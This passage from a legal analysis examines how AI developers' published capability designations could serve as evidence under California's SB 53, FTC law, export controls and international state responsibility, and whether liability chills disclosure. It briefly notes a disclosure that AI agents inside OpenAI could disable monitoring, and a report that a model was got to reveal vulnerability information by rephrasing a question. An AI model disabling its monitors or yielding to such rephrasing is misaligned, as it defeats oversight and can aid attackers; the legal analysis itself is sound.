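The dispute has had no official outcome. The Attorney General's office told Fortune in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed by early December. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state's later suit over the Hugging Face attack rests on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after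 the Hugging Face hack* (2026) adds that the state cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company could disable monitoring. The disputed safeguards address this kind of danger, though the disclosure does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex ever disabled monitoring.

### Why do companies keep two documents?

OpenAI could now avoid much of this dispute, because in May 2026 it named its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53. Anthropic had done something similar in December 2025, when it announced that its Frontier Compliance Framework would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the *Responsible Scaling Policy* would remain a voluntary policy reflecting what the company believes best practice should be.

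The companies have a respectable reason for this, because their own policies and the law do not cover the same risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. California's thresholds are 50 people and $1 billion. Anthropic's voluntary policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, while its compliance document also covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation (Anthropic, 2026).

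A company also has a reason to promise less in a document that the state can enforce. Gallagher describes Anthropic's compliance framework as much thinner than its voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments, but the law does this only for commitments in the compliance document. Two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. SB 53's duty to follow a framework did not prevent this, because the promise was in the voluntary policy.

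OpenAI's two documents show clearly how the split affects a designation. Their cyber thresholds are almost the same, but the consequences differ:

| Model's ability | *Preparedness Framework* | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | High: security controls and safeguards against misuse and misalignment | Tier 2: no fixed safeguards |
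| Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help | Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Tier 3: no fixed safeguards |

Under the compliance document, OpenAI commits to reducing the remaining risk to an acceptable level before it releases a model. OpenAI decides what is acceptable, taking account of its risk tiers and a safety margin. If the Midas Project repeated its allegation about a model released after May, it would have to show that OpenAI's overall judgement was wrong or that the company had not followed its procedure, rather than point to a missing item on a list.

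The voluntary policy may still matter under SB 53, because the ban on misleading statements covers any statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI can break a rule in its *Preparedness Framework* without violating its duty to follow its compliance framework. But if it publicly claims to have followed the rule, the Attorney General can ask whether the claim was materially misleading.

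In a private suit, the victims can quote both documents, and would use the stricter one to show what was feasible. They could also quote OpenAI's statement in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do in real use. After saying that, OpenAI would find it hard to tell a jury that mixed test results were reassuring. But the framework also helps the defence, because OpenAI warns in it that passing a test does not prove that a model has reached a threshold.

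The most valuable evidence may be an unpublished record. OpenAI undertakes to document why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. Suppose Firm A had written in such a record that it assumed the filters caught nearly all dangerous conversations. After the June message about a conversation the filters missed, the firm would have had its own written reason to reconsider.

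### Voluntary promises and the FTC

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices throughout the United States. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if three things are true:

- a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers;
- the consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances;
- the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

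The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. Advertisers must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim at the time they make it. OpenAI's 2025 statement that users "cannot cause severe harm" by the routes it had considered is a factual claim, so the FTC could ask for the tests behind it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has for decades used the law against deceptive practices to pursue companies that broke their own privacy policies. A safety framework is similar, because a company that may be free not to make a promise still can't mislead people about whether it keeps it. Facebook agreed in 2012 to an order about its privacy practices after the FTC accused it of deceiving users, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated the order. A settlement with the FTC could likewise make parts of an AI developer's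 voluntary policy binding.

The FTC's main difficulty in challenging a designation would often be proving that it was material to consumers. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the missing safeguards concerned OpenAI's use of the model inside the company. A programmer choosing a coding tool may not care about those safeguards, so a misleading statement about them might not be deceptive under section 5. Claims about filters on a public chatbot, or about the security of customers' data, are more likely to influence buyers. SB 53 avoids this difficulty because liability under it does not depend on whether the statement affected consumers.

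Private citizens cannot sue under section 5. The FTC has had less power to recover money since *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), in which the US Supreme Court held that the agency could not use its usual route to court to win refunds for consumers. It can still ask for an injunction.

CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had confirmed subpoenaing Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The FTC reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios reported later that month that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not an accusation, and no public complaint against either company appears to have followed by early December. Subpoenas matter for designations because the FTC can use them to compare a published statement with the drafts and messages behind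 it. The FTC would have a much better case if a company's staff privately thought a model had clearly reached a threshold while the company wrote that it could not rule this out.

### The export controls on Anthropic

A regulator may also rely on a designation as evidence that a model is dangerous. A developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" a capability could be more persuasive here than in a tort suit, where a victim usually has to prove that the model more likely than not had the capability. An agency that acts to prevent harm may only need to show a serious risk.

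The US government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 was reportedly triggered by a test by outsiders, not by the company's own designation. On 12 June Anthropic announced that it was taking its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, cites media reports that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had got Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. Amazon took this to the White House, and the export control followed.

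There is no public evidence that the department relied on Anthropic's own statements about what its models could do. The reasoning behind the order is not public, however, so the department may have considered them. Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security company Veracode, complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how the government was deciding.

The department could easily have found such statements. Anthropic had given an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to selected partners and more than 40 other organisations so they could find flaws in critical software. That programme implies that Anthropic thought the model was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, but it also shows that this ability is useful for defence.

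Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the ability as normal for a model that writes secure code. A formal designation in cybersecurity would have made this defence harder, because the government could have cited the company's own assessment. But finding a model dangerous does not show that barring foreigners from using it is the right response.

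A developer facing an export control has fewer protections than a defendant in a tort suit. The rules of evidence do not apply when an agency decides whether to impose one, and US law exempts most of these decisions from the usual court review of agency action. The government could therefore read a precautionary designation as a finding that the model has the capability, and the developer might have little chance to correct the mistake before the control took effect.

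## Could a developer's designation count against its government under a treaty?

Suppose the September attack happens in Germany, and the German government blames the United States, where Firm A has its headquarters. Germany could use the firm's May announcement to show what the US government knew, or should have known, four months before the attack. It could not quote the announcement as an American admission, because international law does not treat a company's words as its government's.

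### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its Articles on State Responsibility in 2001. They are not a treaty, but international courts often apply them as customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. Under the Articles, a state does not answer for private conduct as such. Four provisions matter most for a developer:

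| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | How a designation could qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | State bodies at any level, including regional governments | A government testing institute makes the assessment itself |
| 5 | Private bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority | A statute lets a developer license models for the government |
| 8 | People acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control | A ministry orders a company to designate a model |
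| 11 | Conduct that the state acknowledges and adopts as its own | A government files the company's designation as its own finding |

Firm A's announcement would probably fail all four tests. A law like SB 53 makes a company publish its test results, but it gives the company no governmental power and does not dictate its conclusions.

Funding and close ties are not enough to attribute conduct to a state under Article 8. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that decides disputes between states, found that the United States had heavily subsidised the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. But it did not attribute all their acts to the United States, because that would have required effective control of the operations in question. Buying a developer's models, or even owning the developer, does not by itself make a government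 responsible for what the company publishes.

Article 11 requires more than approval. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, announced that the occupation would continue, and the ICJ held that this made the occupation an act of the Iranian state. A minister who praises Firm A's candour has not adopted its designation, but a regulator that repeats the designation as its own finding in an official order comes much closer. Even then, the state has adopted only a statement about the model, and releasing the model would still be Firm A's act.

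### Responsibility for failing to prevent harm

Germany has a stronger argument that does not depend on attribution. Under the duty of due diligence, states must take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms, including harms by private parties, and a state that does nothing is responsible for its own inaction. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, quoted in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), the ICJ said that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions.

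The classic decision on state knowledge is the ICJ's *Corfu Channel case* (1949). In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 men died. Britain never proved who had laid the mines, but the Court held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The Court said that no state may knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

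The Court did not infer that Albania knew of the mines merely because it controlled the waters. It let Britain rely more freely on indirect evidence, since a foreign state can seldom investigate on the spot, but the inferences had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had been watching the strait closely. Laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, and some of them lay only 500 metres from the coast. When experts sent a blacked-out boat past a lookout position on a moonless night, people on shore could easily see and hear it.

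Albania's duty to warn also depended on how much time it had. If someone had laid the mines only the night before, a general warning to all shipping might have been impossible. But Albanian lookouts had reported the British squadron almost two hours before the first explosion, which left enough time to warn those ships.

In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, the ICJ (2007) found that Serbia had not committed or assisted the genocide at Srebrenica but had failed to prevent it. A state's duty to act begins when it "learns of, or should normally have learned of," a serious risk of genocide. It must then use whatever means are reasonably available to it, even if it is not certain that genocide will occur. How much it must do depends partly on its influence over the likely perpetrators, and Serbia had close political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serbs.

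The Court also held that a state cannot defend itself by proving that its efforts would have failed. This would help Germany, since the US government could hardly avoid responsibility by arguing that a determined attacker would have found another model. But whether those efforts would have worked still matters for compensation. The ICJ awarded Bosnia no compensation for the failure to prevent the genocide, because nobody had shown that Serbian efforts would have averted it.

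A state breaches a duty to prevent an event only if the event happens, however reckless its government was. The Court also said its decision did not establish a general rule for every treaty with a duty of prevention.

### Is "we cannot rule out" enough?

*Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, is the closest match for a precautionary designation. It concerns states that sponsor companies to explore for minerals on the deep seabed. The opinion holds that a sponsoring state must act even when the scientific evidence is insufficient, as long as there are "plausible indications of potential risks". A state that disregards those indications fails to meet its due diligence obligation.

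A developer could say "we cannot rule out" about almost any danger, so the phrase is not an indication of risk by itself. The developer's reasons, such as the outside testers' reports on Claude Opus 4, matter more. Germany should therefore quote the passages in which Firm A explains why it was worried.

The US government would reply that it does not sponsor Firm A and that the opinion is about the marine environment. The Chamber saw only a trend towards making the precautionary approach part of customary law. The best-known version of that approach, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, applies only to threats of serious or irreversible damage and to cost-effective measures. A biological attack would be such a threat, but the two governments would probably argue about whether the measures were cost-effective, much as Firm A and its victims argued about the $20 million team of reviewers.

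### The date on the announcement

A public designation helps Germany show when the other government could have known about the capability. Britain had to rely on lookout posts and a night-time experiment to show what Albania knew, while Germany could show that Firm A's announcement had been on the internet since May. A government that employs specialists to follow AI could hardly argue that it could not have been expected to notice.

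The official who knew need not be senior or work for the national government. Article 4 covers local officials and the governments of states within a federation, and the knowledge in *Corfu Channel* came from coastal lookouts. Germany could argue that the United States knew whatever California's officials had read in the confidential summaries that developers send them under SB 53. This extension of the rule is plausible but not settled, because Article 4 attributes conduct, which is not quite the same as knowledge.

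The claim would be harder if the attacker had used Firm B's model. Germany would have to argue that Firm A's announcement should have led the US government to look at similar models. The court in *Corfu Channel* warned against assuming that a state knows everything that happens on its territory, but a published warning about one model is a good reason to ask about its closest competitors.

After fixing the date, Germany has to show that the US government could have done something useful in the next four months. It could have tested the model, asked companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders more carefully, or restricted access to the model. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic's models shows that the government can restrict access.

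The US government would say that it reasonably relied on Firm A's filters. The ICJ's 2010 decision in *Pulp Mills* suggests that this is not enough if nobody checked them. Argentina had complained about a pulp mill that Uruguay let a company build on the river between the two countries. Interpreting a treaty about the river, the Court held that due diligence requires a state to pass and enforce rules and to monitor private operators. The Court also thought that general international law might now require a state to assess an industrial project that could do significant harm across a border. The assessment must come before the project starts, and monitoring must continue afterwards. In Firm A's case, regular checks might have revealed what the biosecurity tester told her colleague in June.

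In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the ICJ held that Uruguay had breached its duties to cooperate with Argentina but not its duties to protect the river. The judges weighed the data themselves rather than relying on the parties' conflicting interpretations. On one day in January 2008, a Uruguayan pulp mill's waste contained 13 milligrams per litre of a group of chlorine compounds, against a limit of 6. The Court did not find that this breached the duties to protect the river, because Argentina had not shown that it was more than an isolated episode. The Court would probably treat a developer's designation in the same way, by asking for the test results and looking for a consistent pattern.

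Argentina had also said that Uruguay controlled most of the evidence. The Court disagreed, partly because Argentina had gathered plenty of its own. Germany could likewise test Firm A's public model, but it would need the firm's cooperation to test the version without safety training.

The announcement could also help the US government. Albania failed to warn anyone, whereas a public designation gives every government notice at once. The US government could point out that German officials had read the same announcement and had been free to act on it. That would not excuse a failure to supervise Firm A, but Germany would find it hard to claim that it had not been warned.

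### Biological weapons

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent the development, production, acquisition and retention of biological weapons within its territory and anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. Releasing a model does not in itself produce what the treaty bans, because a model is neither a pathogen nor a device for spreading one. But a state that knows a model may help novices make biological weapons has a reason to reconsider which measures are necessary.

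Location is a serious difficulty. If the attacker made the weapon in Ohio, Article IV clearly applies to the United States. If he made it in Hamburg, the duty falls most directly on Germany, and Firm A's announcement could count against the German government instead. To hold the United States responsible, Germany would have to argue that he developed the weapon partly on American territory because the model that helped him ran on servers there. A tribunal would probably not accept this.

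Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, requires every UN member to adopt and enforce effective laws that stop private groups and individuals from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials. Those materials include technology on a state's own control lists that could be used to design or produce such weapons. A government that lists a dangerous model therefore arguably brings it within the resolution, while a government that never lists it can say that the duty to control related materials does not apply. A developer's designation would help to show that the non-listing government's list was out of date, though the resolution leaves states much discretion over which controls are "appropriate".

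### Where could Germany take the claim?

A state that wanted to rely on a developer's designation would have difficulty finding a court to hear its claim. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have consented, and joining the Biological Weapons Convention does not give that consent. A party to the convention can call for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, each have a veto. Russia took allegations about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine to the Council in 2022. The Council rejected its proposal for an investigation, with only Russia and China voting in favour. Security Council Resolution 1540 has a committee that collects reports from governments, but no court enforces the resolution.

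States can consent in other ways. The United Kingdom and Albania signed a special agreement to submit their dispute to the Court after Albania objected to the case Britain had filed alone. Nicaragua relied partly on the disputes clause in its friendship treaty with the United States, but such treaties mostly protect trade and investment, so they would be a poor basis for a claim about an attack. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's authority in 1985, during the Nicaragua case, and China has not given one.

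The UN General Assembly could ask for an advisory opinion, as it did on climate change. The opinion would not bind the United States or award Germany money, but it could clarify what governments must do about dangerous models. Germany could also respond without a court, for example by suspending an obligation it owes the United States. Such countermeasures are lawful only if the other state actually broke the law and the response is proportionate, so Germany would be taking a risk if its main evidence was a hedged announcement.

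### What if a government repeats the designation?

Statements by officials are much more useful to Germany than statements by Firm A. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ said that it gives particular weight to high-ranking officials' statements acknowledging facts unfavourable to their own state, and may treat them as a form of admission. The court also considers how a statement was made public, so an official record carries more weight than a newspaper's account. Suppose the US Commerce Secretary had told Congress in July that Firm A's model could help novices make weapons. Germany could use her words as evidence of what the government knew, even though she was defending her policy.

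A company's announcement does not get this special weight, because Firm A does not represent the United States. But in *Armed Activities* (2005), a case about Uganda's invasion of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Court preferred evidence that dates from the time of the events and comes from people with direct knowledge. It was cautious about material prepared specially for the case or taken from a single source. A system card dates from the time, comes from people with direct knowledge and was not written for a court. But it is a single source, so Germany would want another evaluator's results as well.

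The Court also considers what a government meant by a statement. In 2005 Serbia's ministers publicly condemned the Srebrenica massacre, and Bosnia offered their declaration as an admission of responsibility. The Court found that the declaration was political and clearly not intended as an admission, and gave it no weight. A government that announces strict new rules "because these models are dangerous" could make the same argument, although it would be more convincing as a denial that the government had admitted legal responsibility than as a denial that it knew of the danger.

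In the *Nuclear Tests* cases (1974), the Court held that a state can bind itself by a public declaration if it intends to, even if no other state accepts the promise or gives anything in return. Australia and New Zealand had asked the Court to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the Pacific, and France's president and ministers announced during the proceedings that these tests would end. A president who publicly undertook never to allow the release of a model above a given threshold might therefore bind the country. A company cannot bind its country this way, so the commitments that developers made at the Seoul summit created no duties for their governments.

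### Three clauses for a new treaty

A treaty could settle in advance how much a designation proves. Imagine an agreement under which each party must prevent the release of any model that can give novices significant help in making a biological weapon. The drafters could choose between three clauses:

- **Conclusive:** if a developer designates a model, the model is above the threshold.
- **Trigger:** a designation lets the other parties send inspectors.
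- **No use as proof:** nobody may rely on a designation to show that a model is above the threshold.

The earlier example of a very cautious developer that designates 19 of 20 dangerous models and 40 of 80 harmless ones shows what the first two would do. This also assumes that inspectors correctly judge 90% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones.

| Clause | Dangerous models stopped, out of 20 | Harmless models stopped, out of 80 |
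|---|---|---|
| Conclusive | 19 | 40 |
| Trigger | About 17 | 4 |
| No use as proof | Depends on other evidence | Depends on other evidence |

The conclusive clause stops slightly more of the dangerous models but ten times as many harmless ones. Developers also set different thresholds, so a government could be in breach merely because its companies were more careful than their foreign rivals. Governments would therefore have a reason to discourage designations. If developers then designated only the eight models they were sure about, the clause would stop eight dangerous models instead of 19.

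The third clause removes that pressure but leaves the other parties with little evidence unless they can get test results some other way. It is also ambiguous, because a ban on using designations to prove that a model is above the threshold might still let Germany use one to prove what the US government knew. The drafters would have to specify whether the ban covers that use too.

The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to the trigger clause. Governments collect figures from their chemical companies and declare them to the treaty's inspectorate in their own names, so the figures become the state's own statements without any need for Article 11. For most of the chemicals in the treaty's second category, a government has to declare a plant that handles more than 1 tonne a year, and inspectors may make routine visits to plants that handle more than 10 tonnes. These declarations and routine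 visits don't imply that anyone has done anything wrong.

A declaration under the Chemical Weapons Convention is not conclusive either. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients when it joined in 2013, and inspectors spent years questioning gaps in its account. The treaty also lets any party demand a special inspection of a state it suspects, but no state appears to have demanded one, perhaps because the demand is itself an accusation. An AI treaty would therefore do better to make inspections automatic after a designation than to wait for a rival government to ask for them.

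The best design is probably a combination in which a designation triggers an inspection and only the inspectors' findings can prove a breach. It would need two additions:

- Firm B makes no designations, so the treaty would need another trigger that does not depend on a company's judgement, such as the amount of computing used in training.
- Developers often announce a designation on the day they release the model, which is too late for a treaty that restricts releases. Governments would have to notify the other parties beforehand, as they already do for some planned chemical production.

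## Does the risk of being quoted in court make developers less candid?

A developer's lawyers may have reason to discourage capability designations. If victims can quote a designation in court to prove what the firm knew, the firm may be safer not writing one. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when fear of legal consequences deters people from saying or doing something useful. A treaty that made governments answer for their companies' designations would give those governments a similar reason to discourage them.

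According to Ramakrishnan, bad publicity already gives AI companies a reason not to look for dangers in their own products, and the prospect of lawsuits strengthens it. A developer that tests its model and publishes the results can cite this as proof of reasonable care. But the same records may help victims prove causation, and they show that the company knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals have long had the same incentives.

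Ramakrishnan is especially worried about AI because society depends on the developers themselves to discover risks that nobody yet understands well, such as models evading human control. He adds that regulators push companies in other dangerous industries to test, while AI has no comparable regime. That contrast is weaker now that California and the EU require developers to assess and report some risks.

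Replacing negligence with strict liability would not solve the problem, because victims would still have to prove that the model caused their injury. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. An attacker who downloads the model leaves no logs with the developer, so victims may never be able to show which model the attacker used. Publishing the weights therefore exposes the company to less liability, even though it is the riskier form of release. Under negligence, the developer at least has to worry that a jury will find the release careless.

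Test records can also protect a company. In its answer to the Raine family's suit, OpenAI cited its pre-release testing of GPT-4o and its published safety scorecard. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer's defence was that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. The developers all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, which is hard to argue without having run any tests.

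### Ways to say less

A developer that wanted to give claimants less to quote could do several things:

- **Test less.** It could skip a difficult evaluation, or test only the finished product, whose refusals hide what the model knows.
- **Raise the threshold.** It could redefine "High" so that the same test results no longer call for a designation.
- **Write vaguely.** "Elevated capability in biology" gives weaker notice of a particular danger than "may help a novice grow a known pathogen".
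- **Send findings through lawyers.** It could have staff report worrying results to the legal department and then claim that the messages are confidential.
- **Designate everything.** It could apply the same precautionary label to every model.

Testing less does the most damage, because then nobody learns about the danger, including the people who could have fixed it.

Sending findings through lawyers gives a company only limited protection. In the United States, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so sending a test score to a lawyer does not make the score privileged. MLex (2026) reported that in August 2026, at a trial of several states' claims against Meta, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said the company had improperly redacted lawyers' business advice. Sending findings through lawyers can still do harm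 inside a company, because a biosecurity tester who has to write to a lawyer first may never tell the engineer who runs the filters.

If a company designates every model, readers learn nothing about any particular model from its designation, and the company can truthfully tell a jury that its designations mean very little. The practice is also hard to criticise because the company appears to be hiding nothing.

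### When ignorance is cheaper

An invented example shows when a firm would rather not know how dangerous its model is. Suppose Firm B is about to release a new model, and an attack using it would cause $1 billion in harm. If the firm does no testing, there is a 1% chance of an attack and, if one happens, a 40% chance that a court holds the firm liable. Its expected liability is $1 billion × 1% × 40%, or $4 million.

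Firm B could instead spend $3 million on testing, a designation and safeguards. The chance of an attack would fall to 0.2%, but victims could quote the designation, so the chance of liability after an attack would rise to 70%. Expected liability would be $1.4 million, and the total cost $4.4 million. The firm saves $400,000 by staying ignorant, even though testing would cut the expected harm from $10 million to $2 million.

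Testing reduces Firm B's expected liability from $4 million to $1.4 million, but the firm pays the full $3 million for the precautions and gets only part of the benefit. It decides against testing because the designation raises its chance of liability. If that chance stayed at 40%, precautions and expected liability would total $3.8 million, and Firm B would choose to test. With these figures, the firm prefers not to test only if publishing the designation raises its chance of losing above 50%.

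Courts can reverse the preference for not testing by treating ignorance more harshly. If the chance of liability without testing were 60% instead of 40%, the expected cost of not testing would be $6 million. Any chance above 44% would make testing the cheaper choice. The duty to test in product liability law pushes in this direction. So does a practice Ramakrishnan describes in negligence cases, where judges often accept weaker proof of causation when there is strong evidence that the defendant was careless.

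But Firm B has another option, which is to test the model, install the safeguards and say nothing. Suppose the victims would then win 45% of the time:

| Firm B's choice | Chance of attack | Chance of liability after an attack | Expected liability | Precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No testing | 1% | 40% | $4.0m | none | $4.0m |
| No testing, and courts punish ignorance | 1% | 60% | $6.0m | none | $6.0m |
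| Test, add safeguards, publish a designation | 0.2% | 70% | $1.4m | $3.0m | $4.4m |
| Test, add safeguards, stay silent | 0.2% | 45% | $0.9m | $3.0m | $3.9m |

Staying silent costs firms the least whether or not courts punish ignorance, so a strict duty to test would make them learn about their models but would not make them publish what they learned. The 45% figure is also based on the assumption that the test records will probably stay secret, and the conclusion depends heavily on whether that is realistic.

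### Evidence from hospitals

Nobody appears to have measured a chilling effect on capability designations. The closest large body of research is about medicine, where doctors and hospitals decide whether to tell patients about mistakes that could lead to lawsuits.

The surveys mostly find that people who worry about lawsuits are less open. Lamb, Studdert and Bohmer (2003) surveyed risk managers at a nationally representative sample of American hospitals in early 2002. More than half said they would always disclose a death or serious injury. But when given clinical scenarios, they were much less likely to disclose preventable harm than equally severe unpreventable harm. Reluctance to disclose preventable harm was twice as common at hospitals with major concerns about malpractice suits.

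Surveys in other countries also link fear of legal consequences to less reporting. In *Clinical incident reporting behaviors and associated factors among health professionals*, a survey of 291 staff at an Ethiopian hospital, the odds of reporting incidents frequently were about 68% lower among staff who feared a legal penalty. For example, if half of the staff without this fear reported frequently, only about a quarter of those with it would. In a regional Italian survey cited in *Medical error disclosure*, up to 31% of healthcare providers said they did not report errors because of liability concerns.

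These studies do not show that the fear of lawsuits causes the silence. Hospitals that make more mistakes may both worry more about malpractice and disclose less. The estimate from Ethiopia is also imprecise, since the true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 87%. In that hospital, staff who felt they got no feedback on their reports were just as reluctant as those who feared the law. A developer's evaluators may be similarly reluctant if they never hear what happened to their warnings, and changing the rules of evidence would not fix that.

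The fear also seems greater than the danger, though it has some basis. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, a doctor's disclosure can be admissible in a malpractice suit, and in 2008 only eight American states expressly barred admissions of fault as evidence. But the site also reports that patients are less likely to consider suing when doctors apologise and disclose errors fully. Some hospitals adopted a programme of openness called Communication, Apology, and Resolution, and researchers found that it had no negative liability consequences, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Honesty about medical errors doesn’t boost hospitals’ liability risk, study finds*.

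Doctors are not fully open about adverse events, despite good evidence about the true risk. In *Disclosure of hospital adverse events and its association with patients' ratings*, López, Weissman and Schneider (2009) found that staff had disclosed only 40% of the adverse events in a random sample of adults who had been in hospital, and were less likely to disclose the preventable ones. Professional habits may be part of the reason. In *Why Hospitals Should Disclose Medical Error*, Boothman recalls that when he defended hospitals as a trial lawyer, they expected him to deny malpractice first and find a way to defend the care.

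Lawsuits may also increase openness. Schwartz, a legal scholar, described a dispute between those who think malpractice suits inhibit frank discussion of errors and those who think suits uncover errors and press hospitals to improve. She complained that neither side offered much evidence.

Medicine is an imperfect guide to AI. A doctor who discloses an error alerts a particular patient to a possible claim, whereas a designation describes a danger before anyone is hurt, so developers should be less afraid to publish one. But the reassuring results from medicine probably depend on a relationship that developers lack. A patient may forgive a doctor who apologises and a hospital that offers to put things right, but the victims of a biological attack have never met Firm A, and a system card offers them nothing. The finding that people grow cautious when they fear lawsuits therefore seems more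 likely to apply to AI than the finding that honesty does little harm to those who disclose.

### Do companies stop repairing things?

The rule on subsequent remedial measures also rests on a chilling argument, that companies will make fewer repairs if juries can hear about them. Courts have acted on this argument for well over a century, with surprisingly little evidence for it. California is the obvious place to look, because since *Ault* in 1974 its courts have let claimants in strict liability cases use later design changes as evidence. No study appears to have shown that manufacturers became slower to fix their products as a result.

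Such a study would be hard to do. A company that sells the same car in every state will not leave it dangerous in California alone, so any effect would spread across the country. The company also has strong reasons to make the repair anyway, as the court in *Ault* pointed out. A developer has similar reasons to add safeguards after an attack, but much less reason to publish a designation, because silence does not cause more accidents in the way that a missing filter can. Developers may therefore stop publishing warnings even if companies keep making repairs.

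### Meta's research in court

Meta hired social scientists more than a decade ago to study how its services affected users. In March 2026 it lost two jury trials within two days. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). SentiSense's *Meta's Court Debacles Raise Concerns Over AI R&D and Consumer Safety* reports that half of the award was punitive damages and that the civil penalties in the other case, in New Mexico, were $375 million.

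Meta's own research was important at both trials. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both, said the findings seemed to contradict the way Meta presented itself in public (Vanian (2026), in *Meta’s court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*). *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield*, a Bloomberg Government commentary, advised in-house lawyers that every internal debate over features that keep users engaged is now potential evidence. Eberly, in *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure*, expects that legal risk may make some AI company leaders less willing to support research that could expose harm.

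There are signs that Meta became less open, but the cause is uncertain. According to TechDefused, Boland said that Meta's research teams had once worked with relative freedom but no longer appeared to. He is a former employee, so he may not know how they work now. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, leaked internal documents in 2021, years before any verdict, and the damage to Meta's reputation could by itself explain new restrictions. Yuan (2026) reported in *Former researcher accuses Meta of suppressing findings, Tennessee jury hears* that, at a trial in Tennessee in August 2026, a former researcher accused Meta of suppressing and interfering with internal research. This is an allegation, and companies can suppress research for many reasons.

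Some evidence suggests that the risk of being quoted in court does not always make people less candid. The documents in the states' August trial included an internal Meta chat from 2023, when the states' investigation was already advanced and they were a few months from suing. People at Meta were evidently still writing damaging things to each other at that point. Legal risk may affect what a company commissions and publishes more than what its staff type in a chat.

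The verdicts also do not punish research itself. In New Mexico, the jury found that Meta had misled users about safety, according to Cybersecurity for Democracy's *C4D and the Courts*. A company's internal findings are most harmful to it when they contradict its public statements. It can remove the contradiction by doing less research or by telling the public more, for example by publishing a capability designation. AI developers might conclude from the Meta cases that they should stop testing, but disclosure would protect them better, at least against claims of deception.

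### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1*, the document a company files in the United States before first selling shares to the public, became public on 26 October 2026. It contains about 69,800 words on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). More than 90 of its roughly 300 pages cover what could go wrong.

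Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that its public positions on AI safety and regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company listed investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas as possible consequences. The company also said it expected to keep speaking out.

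Anthropic has reason to worry. In February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk. A federal trial court ruled in August that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

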